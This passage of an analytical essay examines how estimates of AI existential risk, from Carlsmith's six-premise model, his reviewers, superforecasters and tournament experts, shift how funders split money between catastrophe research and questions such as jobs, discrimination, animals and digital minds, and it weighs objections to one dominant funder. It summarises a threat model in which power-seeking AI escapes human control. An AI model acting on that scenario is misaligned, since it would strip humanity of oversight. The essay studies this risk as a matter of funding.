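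Dickens argues that work on AI and animal welfare deserves more money because there is perhaps a 20% chance that AI that serves humans well will still be bad for animals, while the work gets much less than 20% of what AI safety gets. This comparison also depends on the chance that AI turns out misaligned. If that chance is 50%, then AI is aligned but bad for animals in 10% of futures, and a funding ratio of 20% is correct if the stakes and tractability are equal. If the chance of misalignment is only 10%, AI is aligned but bad for animals in 18% of futures, and on the same assumptions animals should get almost twice as much money as alignment. A funder who is less worried about misalignment should therefore be more interested in animals. Few would accept that the stakes are equal, but a funder would have to think that they differ enormously, or that the work on animals is close to hopeless,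 to defend the present gap.

Some evidence suggests that progress is possible. People at AI companies told Dickens that it isn't very hard to get a company to pay attention to animal welfare, and that one leading company already tests its models for it. But he doubts that today's training methods will work on much more capable systems, and the pooled fund's organisers say they are still learning what works. If they are right that only about $500,000 of strong projects exist within their scope, a sudden $27 million would mostly be wasted. That would justify a small budget for now and a serious effort to find more projects.

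### Verdicts

The table gives the main reason for low funding in each case, whether or not funders stated it.

| Question | Known funding | Main reason for low funding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and surveillance | Part of a $500m foundation pledge over five years; public spending unknown | Other people's money, which AI safety funders imply more than state | Justified for funders who give extinction far more weight; too little evidence for others |
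| Jobs and inequality | $200m from Anthropic, $10–30m from Coefficient Giving's wider call, part of Humanity AI | Low importance and other people's money | Mostly justified on the funders' values, but the claim that harm will be gradual is now weak |
| Political advocacy | About 56 full-time US advocates in 2025; over $63m in election spending by Public First in 2026 | Law, tax and fear of doing harm | Legal limits explain much of the gap but say nothing about merit; fear of harm could justify more of it, with an estimate |
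| Many interacting AI systems | Part of Macroscopic Ventures' budget; no separate total | None stated | Too little evidence |
| Digital minds | A consortium since 2025, with $2.5m of vetted projects unfunded | Donor's attention, conviction and reputation | Good Ventures' withdrawal was largely outside the criteria, and it has partly reversed it |
| AI's effects on animals | About $500,000 in one pooled fund, plus a few small organisations | Few projects ready to fund | A small budget may be justified for now; the size of the gap is uncertain |

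## How far the probability estimates vary

The more likely a funder thinks an AI catastrophe is, the more easily they can defend spending little on discrimination or jobs. In the two-question example, where a funder divides $100 million and nobody else pays for either question, A gets more than half the money if the probability of the harm behind it is above 1%, and less than half if it is below 1%. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1%, as do estimates that a funder commissioned itself.

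### Six premises

Joe Carlsmith published a detailed estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working at Open Philanthropy. He considers one route to catastrophe, in which people build AI systems that seek power in unintended ways and then permanently lose control of them. He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Open Philanthropy then commissioned reviews of the report and published twelve reviewers' probabilities.

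| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 10% to over 99% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% to 80% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% |
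| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5% or less to 95% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% |

The ranges leave out the estimates from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who merged several premises, and one anonymous answer to the last premise that may rest on a misreading.

Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress can't account for all of that increase, because the result would be only 7.9% if the first premise were certain and the other five stayed the same.

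He acknowledged that the original estimate was unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In the two-question example, a change from 1% to 10% would raise B's share from $9.1 million to $50 million without any new evidence.

The method can understate the risk. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to come out as less likely. Carlsmith also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so the product is a lower bound. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. In the other direction, Carlsmith generally suspected that very specific pictures of the future tend to be wrong, and he described the people he talked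 to most about AI risk as "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it. Karnofsky had the same worry about his staff in 2016.

The report also sets aside two questions a funder needs to answer, which are what anyone could do to lower the risk and how that compares with work on other problems. Carlsmith's 5% is therefore one part of an estimate of importance and doesn't measure tractability or neglectedness.

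### What the reviewers thought

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by Soares. The highest was almost four million times the lowest. Without the two highest and two lowest, the estimates still ranged from 0.4% to 30%, a 75-fold difference. Four of the twelve were below 1%, four were at 12% or above, and the median was a little under 3%.

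Thorstad's figure looks absurd to some readers. In the discussion below *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, one reader laughed at it and recommended calibration training, which teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right. Another replied that extremely low probabilities are fine in principle, since anyone who divides their belief among millions of possibilities has to give most of them very little. That is correct, but it doesn't show that this possibility is one of them. Most of the gap between Thorstad and Carlsmith comes from two premises. Thorstad gave 0.1% to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build and 0.5% to the claim that the damage would grow into permanent loss of power. Those two answers alone lower his result by a factor of 32,000 relative to Carlsmith's. Critics who want to defend his number have to defend those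 answers, which are also where funders can concentrate if they want to dismiss it.

Thorstad gave the first premise a probability of 75%, higher than Carlsmith did. The anonymous academic with the second-lowest estimate thought it almost certain that the systems would be feasible. People like these have little reason to worry more when they hear of rapid AI progress, because they already expected it and doubted the steps that come after it.

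Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. As of May 2023, they rated the first three premises as more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three as much less likely. They put the probability of serious damage from power-seeking at 25%, and the probability of that damage growing into permanent loss of power at only 5%. Their overall estimate was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the six premises gives only 0.2%, so even this group's answer depends on whether they are asked for the overall probability or for the probability of each premise.

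Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, he doubted that their record carried over to such distant questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. These are reasonable grounds, though the last would let him discount almost any amount of disagreement. In fairness to his employer, it paid for both sets of reviews, and most of the reviewers gave a lower probability than Carlsmith had.

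### Four months of argument

The reviewers mostly worked alone, so perhaps they would have agreed more if they had argued with one another. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this between June and October 2022. It brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Most superforecasters had earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains.

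The 169 participants forecast alone, then in teams, and had incentives to write persuasive explanations. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians for 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

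The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', though only 29 experts answered. The ranking of risks also depends on the event being forecast. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Two funders who accepted these forecasts could therefore disagree about whether AI or nuclear risk is more important, if one counted any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and the other counted only extinction.

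Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. They find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing clues, and less puzzling if people were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions where they would not soon be shown to be wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. This gives critics some support, although confirmation bias could equally have kept the superforecasters from changing their views.

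The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. The best fifth of the superforecasters by this measure put extinction at 0.088%, and the best fifth of the AI experts put it at 0.24%, both well below their groups' medians. These figures would support the sceptics if predicting other people's forecasts well is a sign of good judgement about AI. But the AI experts' figure comes from only five people, and Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may have done well because they belong to a small social circle and know how its members think.

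The makeup of both groups also gives some reason for doubt. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the gap between their estimates may partly reflect who had already joined the community that worries about AI. Several participants later complained about careless answers, including some from people counted as superforecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the original hope was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and reach a consensus. The tournament instead produced two medians, and a funder still has to choose between them or decide how to weigh them.

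Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that, by 2070, AI could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high as the superforecasters'.

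The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive version in April and May 2023 with eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, so the 170-fold difference doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The study is more useful as a test of persuasion under good conditions, and persuasion mostly failed again. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the dispute can't come from a lack of information or of contact with opposing views, because the participants had plenty of both.

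This result weakens the argument that the framework is useful because it gives opponents separate beliefs to dispute. Carlsmith's premises do this better than most, but the tournaments suggest that even months of well-informed debate may barely change what either side believes.

### Does a better record on AI settle it?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares some of the tournament's short-range forecasts with what happened, covering the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. Participants had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3%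 likely and experts 8.6%.

This gives a funder only weak reason to trust the experts about extinction too. Over all 38 questions, which also covered clean energy, weapons and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. People who did well on the short-range questions were just as worried about long-range risks as people who did badly.

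Even a funder who switched entirely from the superforecasters' estimate to the experts' would raise their probability of extinction only eightfold. In the two-question example, that would reduce B's share from about $72 million to $25 million, a large cut that still leaves B with a substantial programme.

The institute's newer panel, which began in June 2025 and questions experts in regular waves, also seems to have underestimated AI progress. In one wave, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that results published after the survey closed suggested these forecasts were far too low. The panel has so far produced little evidence about catastrophe. In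 a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its staff explained that they usually study risk in separate projects, with people who know the particular danger well, and would add some risk questions to later waves. The surprises of the past few years are therefore good evidence about Carlsmith's first premise but much weaker evidence about his third and fifth, on which his reviewers' answers differed by the largest factors.

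### Different words, different numbers

So far the numbers have varied between people. They also vary within a single group when the question changes.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and randomly gave them different wordings of some questions. Respondents gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Respondents also gave a 10% chance by 2027 on the task wording and by 2037 on the occupation wording. A funder who wants work that matters within 20 years could reach a different view of how urgent AI is depending on which wording they cite.

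An experiment with the general public produced a far larger gap. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number, with different examples, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Members of the public rarely think about such tiny probabilities, so the question probably influenced their answers. Specialists may be less easily influenced, but the 2022 tournament's background material on AI also gave participants cues. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant suspected that some forecasters treated the highest estimates in the material as the most extreme opinion a sensible person could hold.

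Superforecasters' forecasts were also inconsistent with each other. When asked directly, they gave a median probability of 3.75% that AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. But when researchers put their forecasts of computing costs and spending into a model by Ajeya Cotra, the result was about 35%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The superforecasters could reasonably reject her model, but the ninefold gap between the two figures is slightly larger than the gap between superforecasters and experts on extinction. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the same group gave 13% when the question was about AI that could replace human labour cheaply or transform the world as much, with no condition on growth.

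The estimates are still informative, since a person who says 5% expresses a different view from one who says 0.1%. But a funder who reports one figure from one wording of the question leaves out an uncertainty that may be as large as the difference between rival groups of experts.

### Paying people to change the number

Two funders have offered money for arguments that might change their minds about these probabilities. The first was Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Hadshar's comparison of forecasts lists the fund's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 as 5.8%, and the lower threshold for one of its prizes as 1.4%. An essay could win that prize by persuading the fund to cut its estimate to about a quarter of its original value.

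These terms show how large a change the fund considered important. In the two-question example, lowering the estimate from 5.8% to 1.4% raises B's share from $15 million to $42 million, although A still comes first. The tournament's superforecasters already disagreed that strongly, putting extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, well below the threshold. The fund collapsed in November 2022, before the contest could affect its grants.

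Alex Bates wrote *Dissolving AI Risk* for the Future Fund's prize, and it became one of the winners of Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. Bates argued that people misjudge what happens when they multiply several uncertain probabilities. One low probability anywhere in the chain makes the product low, so most possible worlds are fairly safe even if the average risk is high. His headline estimate of the probability of catastrophe was about 1.6%.

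Bates got this figure by using the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. A commenter on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk* objected that this is the wrong way to combine possible worlds, and the commenter seems to be right. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. The geometric mean is 2%, but over many such worlds, catastrophe would happen about 10% of the time. An expected-value calculation should therefore use the ordinary average. Using the geometric mean would raise B's share from $9 million to $33 million without good reason. Bates still has a point about where the money should go, because under his model a funder gains a lot by finding out which kind of world it is in.

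Open Philanthropy does not appear to have announced any change in its grants because of the contest. Its commitments to AI safety then grew about sixfold in two years, so if the winning entries lowered its estimate of the risk, other considerations outweighed that change. A prize is a real sign that a funder wants criticism, and this one was small compared with what Open Philanthropy now spends. But the funder also judges the entries, and publishing its estimate before and after the contest, along with the grants that depended on it, would have been more informative.

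Open Philanthropy has also funded research on AI risks other than catastrophe. Karger and Kuusela (2026) acknowledge its support for their paper on forecasts of AI's economic effects. Studies like this could eventually supply a probability for questions like B, which nobody has tried nearly as hard to estimate as A.

### Where the ranking flips

The table applies the estimates above to the two-question example. B's harm still has a 10% probability and a tenth of the stakes of A's, both questions are equally tractable, and nobody else funds either.

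| Whose estimate | Probability of A's harm | B's share of $100m |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | over 77% | under $1.3m |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% | $4.8m |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | $16.7m |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | $25.0m |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters, 2023 | 1% | $50.0m |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | $72.5m |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.12% | $89.3m |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | all but $2,000 |

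The estimates aren't strictly comparable. Some are for extinction and others for any permanent loss of human control, and some stop at 2070 while others run to 2100. Adjusting for these differences might change the figure in a row by a factor of a few, but it would hardly make all the rows in the table agree. The critics are right that the result depends on whose probabilities are used.

Two estimates that most people would call similar can determine whether the funder should give B any money at all. If other people already spend $20 million on B, the funder should add nothing once the probability of A's harm reaches 5%. Carlsmith's original estimate is 5%, so under it the funder would add nothing. Under the tournament experts' estimate of 3%, the funder would add $10 million.

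The table is biased towards B because it varies the probability of A's harm from person to person but uses the same probability of B's harm for everyone. Someone who thinks advanced AI is a century away will probably doubt both that it will destroy humanity and that it will soon destroy millions of jobs. If both harms need the same technology, the probability that it arrives is a factor in both weights and cancels out when the two are compared.

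Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, both put the overall risk at 2% for different reasons. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that the relevant systems would be feasible by 2070, but thought they would be quite dangerous if they were. The engineer gave a 90% chance and expected people to correct most of the problems in time. If the systems are feasible, the risk is about 20% on Wallace's estimates and about 2.2% on the engineer's. If B's harm has a 10% chance of happening once the technology exists, Wallace should give B $4.8 million and the engineer should give it $31 million. They would therefore disagree about what to study within AI, even though they would agree about how AI compares with malaria.

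A funder's choice of questions may therefore depend less on its views about how soon AI will arrive than on its views about how hard AI will be to control. Funders have published more about timing than about control. In 2016, Karnofsky gave a number for the arrival of transformative AI but none for catastrophe, and the reasons for the 2026 expansion are mainly about speed.

### A donor who dislikes long shots

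All these calculations assume that the funder cares only about expected value. Many people would rather do some good for certain than take a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount.

Suppose $1 million spent on AI safety has one chance in 100,000 of preventing a disaster that would kill eight billion people, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 80,000 lives, while the same money given to a reliable health charity saves 200. These figures are invented, but they show why expected value favours AI so strongly. If a donor dislikes long shots and squares each probability before multiplying, the AI grant is worth less than one life and the charity is still worth 200. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, which compares spending on different causes, lets donors try out broadly similar attitudes to risk.

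The effect of risk aversion depends on which risk the donor wants to avoid. The donor in that example wants to avoid making no difference. A donor who instead wants to avoid the world turning out terribly would give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which makes AI safety look better than it does under plain expected value. Risk aversion can therefore support either side, so a funder who appeals to it has to specify which kind.

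Squaring the probabilities can also change the order of questions within AI. Suppose A's harm has a 1% probability with stakes of 10, and B's has a 10% probability with stakes of 0.1. A's weight is again ten times B's, and B gets $9.1 million. A donor who squares the probabilities gives A and B equal weight, so B gets half the money. This donor and the one who doesn't square them have the same beliefs about AI, so a critic who disputed only their forecasts would miss the source of their disagreement.

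### What enormous stakes protect

Although these estimates vary, funders can reasonably argue that even a sceptic's probability could justify paying to prevent a bad enough catastrophe.

Suppose that $1 billion of AI safety work would remove a hundredth of whatever risk of extinction there is, and that the best alternative saves a life for $5,000. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, AI safety work saves more lives per dollar in expectation if the risk is above 0.25%. The tournament's AI experts gave estimates well above that, and the estimates from its superforecasters and ten of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers are also above it. The sceptical group's estimate, 0.12%, is below it. But if preserving the future is worth even a hundred times as much as saving the people alive now, the threshold falls to 0.0025%, well below the sceptical group's estimate.

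The threshold depends just as much on the invented figure for tractability. If $1 billion removed a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would rise tenfold, and a funder who used the superforecasters' estimate and counted only present people would reject AI safety. Nobody in these studies estimated tractability, so a funder can't rely on the size of the stakes alone.

The tournament offers some evidence that people who doubt the risk can still support funding work on it. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Superforecasters who were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion, in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar attributes the difference to a belief that AI was underfunded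 at the margin, which is the kind of reasoning the framework recommends. But participants could choose only among existential risks, not causes such as malaria, and AI safety had far less money in 2022 than it has now.

So reviewers can disagree a good deal about the risk and still choose AI safety as a cause, but the choice between A and B depends more on their estimates. Of the ten reviewers who would fund AI safety on the figures above, two put the risk below 1% and would give B more than half of the $100 million.

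For many questions within AI safety, the size of the stakes makes no difference. Suppose a funder is dividing money between research on the dangers of a single AI system and research on the dangers of many interacting systems. If interacting systems account for a quarter of the risk of permanent catastrophe and both lines of research are equally tractable, that topic should get a quarter of the money. This holds whether the total risk is 40% or 0.4%, and whether or not the future contains trillions of people, because these numbers scale the value of both topics equally. The funder needs to know how the risk divides, but the surveys and tournaments mostly asked about the total. A donor's estimate of the total risk, however high, therefore can't explain or justify neglecting interacting systems.

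If B's harm is temporary, a funder who values the future highly enough would give A far more than B. If B's stakes are one ten-thousandth of A's, for example, B gets about $260,000 even at the superforecasters' 0.38% for A. That result depends on how much future people count, which no forecast can settle. It also assumes that B could never do lasting harm. If B had a 0.5% chance of causing harm as bad and as permanent as A's, the value of the future would multiply both weights, and B would get more than half the money at 0.38% for A. Surveillance that kept a dictatorship in power indefinitely might be such a harm. Carlsmith's estimate excludes it because he left out futures in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

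## Whether private judgements may set a research agenda

A funder can use forecasts to estimate how likely a harm is, but not to decide how much future people count or whether preventing extinction should come before reducing injustice. A funder has to answer these moral questions before estimating importance, and the answers affect what other people get paid to study. Some critics think the donors' answers are wrong. Others object to a few donors deciding these questions, or distrust the ideas the donors started from.

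### Values in the estimate of importance

The simplest objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To estimate importance, a funder has to compare different kinds of harm to different people.
2. No measurement or forecast settles how much each harm should count.
3. Any ranking of problems by importance therefore contains a moral judgement.

The argument is sound. Suppose one project would prevent 100 wrongful arrests in a district where the police already treat people badly, and another would prevent 120 spread evenly across the country. A funder who wants the greatest total benefit picks the second, while one who gives extra weight to the worst off may pick the first. Both can defend their choices within the framework.

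Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe a similar difference between researchers. Work on alignment mostly reflects utilitarian values, which favour the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while work on AI ethics gives priority to people who already live with oppression or disadvantage. The two groups of researchers also disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, so some of their apparent moral disagreement may be about that likelihood.

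A ranking isn't wrong just because it contains a moral judgement, since any other ranking would contain one too. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that the judgement in this one is unusual. They call the dominant view in research on existential risk the "techno-utopian approach" and find three beliefs in it: transhumanism, the view that there is value in humans becoming something more than human; total utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the greatest total well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future can outweigh effects on people alive today. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

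The survey is not enough to support Cremer and Kemp's argument. Philosophers had no consensus on moral theory, so a donor who adopted a rival theory would probably be in a minority too. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be true, and object mainly to relying on one such view exclusively. A donor can also fear extinction without holding any of the three beliefs, because it would kill everyone alive today. The three beliefs matter much more when a funder decides how little to spend on preventing other harms.

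### How much is the future worth?

Counting future people can multiply the stakes of extinction by millions. David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate of any of Carlsmith's reviewers, argues that the stakes may be modest even if future people count fully.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a model in which every century of human life is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand. A higher risk makes extinction more likely but leaves less future to save, and the two effects cancel, so cutting this century's risk in half is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

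Suppose AI accounts for half of all extinction risk, and a research programme would remove a hundredth of AI's share. In this model, the programme is worth a two-hundredth of a century, or six months of human life. Now suppose AI is certain to destroy jobs and so make everyone's life a tenth worse for ten years, and equally tractable research would remove a hundredth of that harm. This research is worth a ten-thousandth of a century, or just under four days. The extinction research is worth fifty times as much, so a funder with $100 million should give the jobs research about $2 million if nobody else pays for either. That would pay for a small programme, whereas a funder who thinks the future is worth millions of centuries would give the jobs research almost nothing.

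Thorstad's model doesn't make AI safety a poor use of money. A programme that gave eight billion people six months of life each would provide four billion years of life. If it cost $1 billion, each year would cost 25 cents, compared with Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for the best health charities. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) examines a far less cost-effective plan, which would spend $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. If the total risk of extinction is 20% a century, that plan costs between $250 and $3.1 million per year of life, depending on how common biological catastrophes are. Critics can use his work to deny that the stakes of extinction outweigh all other considerations, but they still have to argue about tractability.

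Thorstad also thinks longtermists make small reductions in risk sound easier than they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a billion-year future and calculates the benefit of lowering the risk of losing it by a millionth of a percentage point. To have even that small a chance of surviving a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk in every century to nearly one in a million. People alive today can affect this century's risk but have little control over the risk in later centuries.

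Population forecasts could reduce the stakes further. According to one projection that Thorstad cites, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. A popular longtermist estimate is 50 million billion. Forecasting birth rates over centuries is risky, but the larger number is an estimate of how many people the Earth could support and doesn't predict how many people will choose to have children.

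Longtermists reply that the danger may be temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, the value of reducing it now rises 160-fold, and the jobs programme gets about $12,500 instead of $2 million. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will bring such a drop, but he leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might. A well-controlled AI might guard against other dangers or help people settle other planets. Even a 10% chance of this scenario raises the expected value of reducing the risk about 17-fold, and the jobs programme then gets about $120,000.

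This reply restores much of the value of the future, but only for people who also believe that a technology dangerous enough to end humanity could make it almost permanently safe, and who are willing to act on a modest chance of that. A donor who dislikes long shots can reasonably decline to act on that chance.

The reply also implies that funders should give very high priority to research on the interests of digital minds. If people have few children, an enormous future population would probably have to consist mostly of digital minds, and a funder who counts them to show that extinction would be terrible can't consistently treat their welfare as a minor concern. Yet Good Ventures withdrew from this subject in 2024.

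### Who should choose the questions?

Even if a donor's values are reasonable, other people may want a say. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that a research agenda should match what representatives of people with different needs and values would choose after careful discussion. He calls science that meets this standard "well-ordered". The representatives would learn from researchers what each line of work might achieve and from one another why it matters, and many would change their preferences. Kitcher opposes a simple vote because uninformed voters could reject research that would help them.

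The standard applies even if nobody holds this discussion. A private donor could in principle pick the agenda that the representatives would have chosen, and a parliament could fail to. Funders can also use the standard in their favour. If informed people would want the world to spend more on preventing AI catastrophe than it does, donors who pay for such research bring science closer to Kitcher's ideal. But the same people might also want more research on surveillance or jobs, and donors are unlikely to find out how much by asking only people who share their priorities.

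Under Kitcher's approach, future people would need representatives too, which helps funders who worry about extinction. But Bostrom's billion-year future would contain so many people that their representatives could outvote everyone else. Anyone using the approach must therefore decide how much future people count morally before choosing who takes part.

Political philosophers who write about philanthropy care more about who makes a decision than whether it is right. Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large foundation exercises public power with little accountability, because it answers to neither customers nor voters. He still defends foundations when they support a variety of causes and pay for long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid. AI safety was that kind of experiment in 2015. Because Reich's defence relies partly on variety, it is less convincing for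 an established field that depends on one main funder.

Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a gift can do good and still put other people in a subordinate position. If she is right, even a perfect record on cost-effectiveness would not answer the complaint about legitimacy.

Applied to AI, the complaint looks like this:

1. People should have some say in decisions that seriously affect them.
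2. The choice of which AI risks to study seriously affects nearly everyone.
3. A few donors make much of that choice without giving other people a say.
4. The choice therefore lacks legitimacy.

The opening premise is too broad as it stands. A chemist who looks for a new antibiotic instead of a cancer drug may affect millions of patients, but most people wouldn't say the chemist needs those patients' permission. Paying someone to study a question doesn't force anybody else to do anything.

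Critics can repair the argument by pointing to the effect of private research money on public decisions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the boundaries of a field influence who counts as an expert and whose concerns enter political discussions. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI policy. When a government consults experts whose careers a donor has paid for, the donor has some influence over laws that everyone must obey. This version of the complaint is much stronger, but it applies far more to policy work than to, say, the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason.

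### The funders' replies when one funder dominates

The most natural reply is that donors may spend their own money as they like. A commenter on Cremer's forum post about *Democratising Risk* asked whether an animal rights funder may favour applicants who care about animals. Surely it may, because if one funder in twenty cares only about animals, everyone else can apply to the other nineteen.

The reply "it's my money" is weaker when one funder supplies most of the money, as Coefficient Giving did in 2025. That funder may still refuse any grant, but its refusal can nearly decide whether anyone does the research. The money also isn't purely private. Where a donor saves 37 cents in tax on each dollar given, other taxpayers in effect cover more than a third of the gift. Chiara Cordelli argues that wealthy people who have benefited from unjust institutions owe some of their giving as reparation,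 so they aren't free to direct it wherever they like. Few donors would agree, but anyone who defends a funding choice by saying "it's my money" has to assume she is wrong.

A dominant funder can also discourage criticism without meaning to. In the same post, Cremer says some senior researchers tried to stop her and Kemp from publishing, largely because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. She didn't know whether the fear was warranted. Several grantmakers, including people at Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, replied that the paper wouldn't count against anyone, and some offered to pay for more criticism. Neither Cremer nor the commenters named a grant that anyone had lost because of the paper.

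The grantmakers were probably sincere, and her account is no evidence of retaliation. It is some evidence that researchers censor themselves, though she co-wrote the paper and describes only one dispute. Researchers with no other source of funding can fear a funder that has never punished anyone. Assurances help, but a second large funder would probably help more.

Funders can also reply that others are free to pay for the work they leave out. This reply is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2025, because the other AI safety funders expect to give far more. Humanity AI's foundations also pay for work on present harms. But another donor may be unable to fill a gap if the necessary skills exist mainly in organisations that the dominant funder built. A foundation that wants a safety laboratory to study discrimination has to draw the laboratory's staff away from better-funded work. The separation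 between safety and ethics researchers makes that harder.

Funders point out that public bodies neglect questions too. These bodies did little about AI safety in 2015, and public money doesn't guarantee that the public gets a say. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* describes a similar problem in physics, where people feared that certain experiments might cause a disaster. The managers of the experimental facilities chose which scientists to consult, and those scientists used their personal standards to decide how much risk was acceptable. The article objects that such standards, however sincere, may not match the opinion of the public or of experts on risk.

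Critics should compare donors with real governments instead of with Kitcher's imaginary representatives, because real governments can be ignorant or captured by special interests. But these failures also make a dominant donor's choices more important. If governments ignore a question, that donor may be the only one who could pay for it.

Open Philanthropy's more ambitious answer was "worldview diversification", which Karnofsky proposed in a 2016 essay. It means putting significant money behind each set of values and beliefs that the funder finds highly plausible. One worldview might give priority to the distant future, another to people alive today, and a third might also count animals. Karnofsky's reasons included diminishing returns and the chance that the funder's favourite worldview is wrong. A funder that spreads its money this way doesn't have to decide how many chickens or future people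 are worth one person alive now.

Diversifying across worldviews protects malaria funding from being moved to AI, but it does much less to protect neglected questions within AI. If the whole AI safety budget is assigned to the worldview that puts catastrophe first, the funder will use only that worldview to judge a proposal about discrimination. Another part of the organisation can fund such questions, as Coefficient Giving did for jobs through its call for proposals on AI in poorer countries. Diversification worked as intended in that case, but the call is worth only 1–3% of what the organisation expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

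The funder also decides which worldviews are plausible enough to receive a budget. An egalitarian or a believer in reparations may find that none of the budgets reflects their values, and a donor can later lose conviction, as Moskovitz did. Worldview diversification therefore doesn't give anyone outside the organisation a say, though it is a good answer to the charge that a funder relies entirely on one moral theory.

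### Where the questions came from

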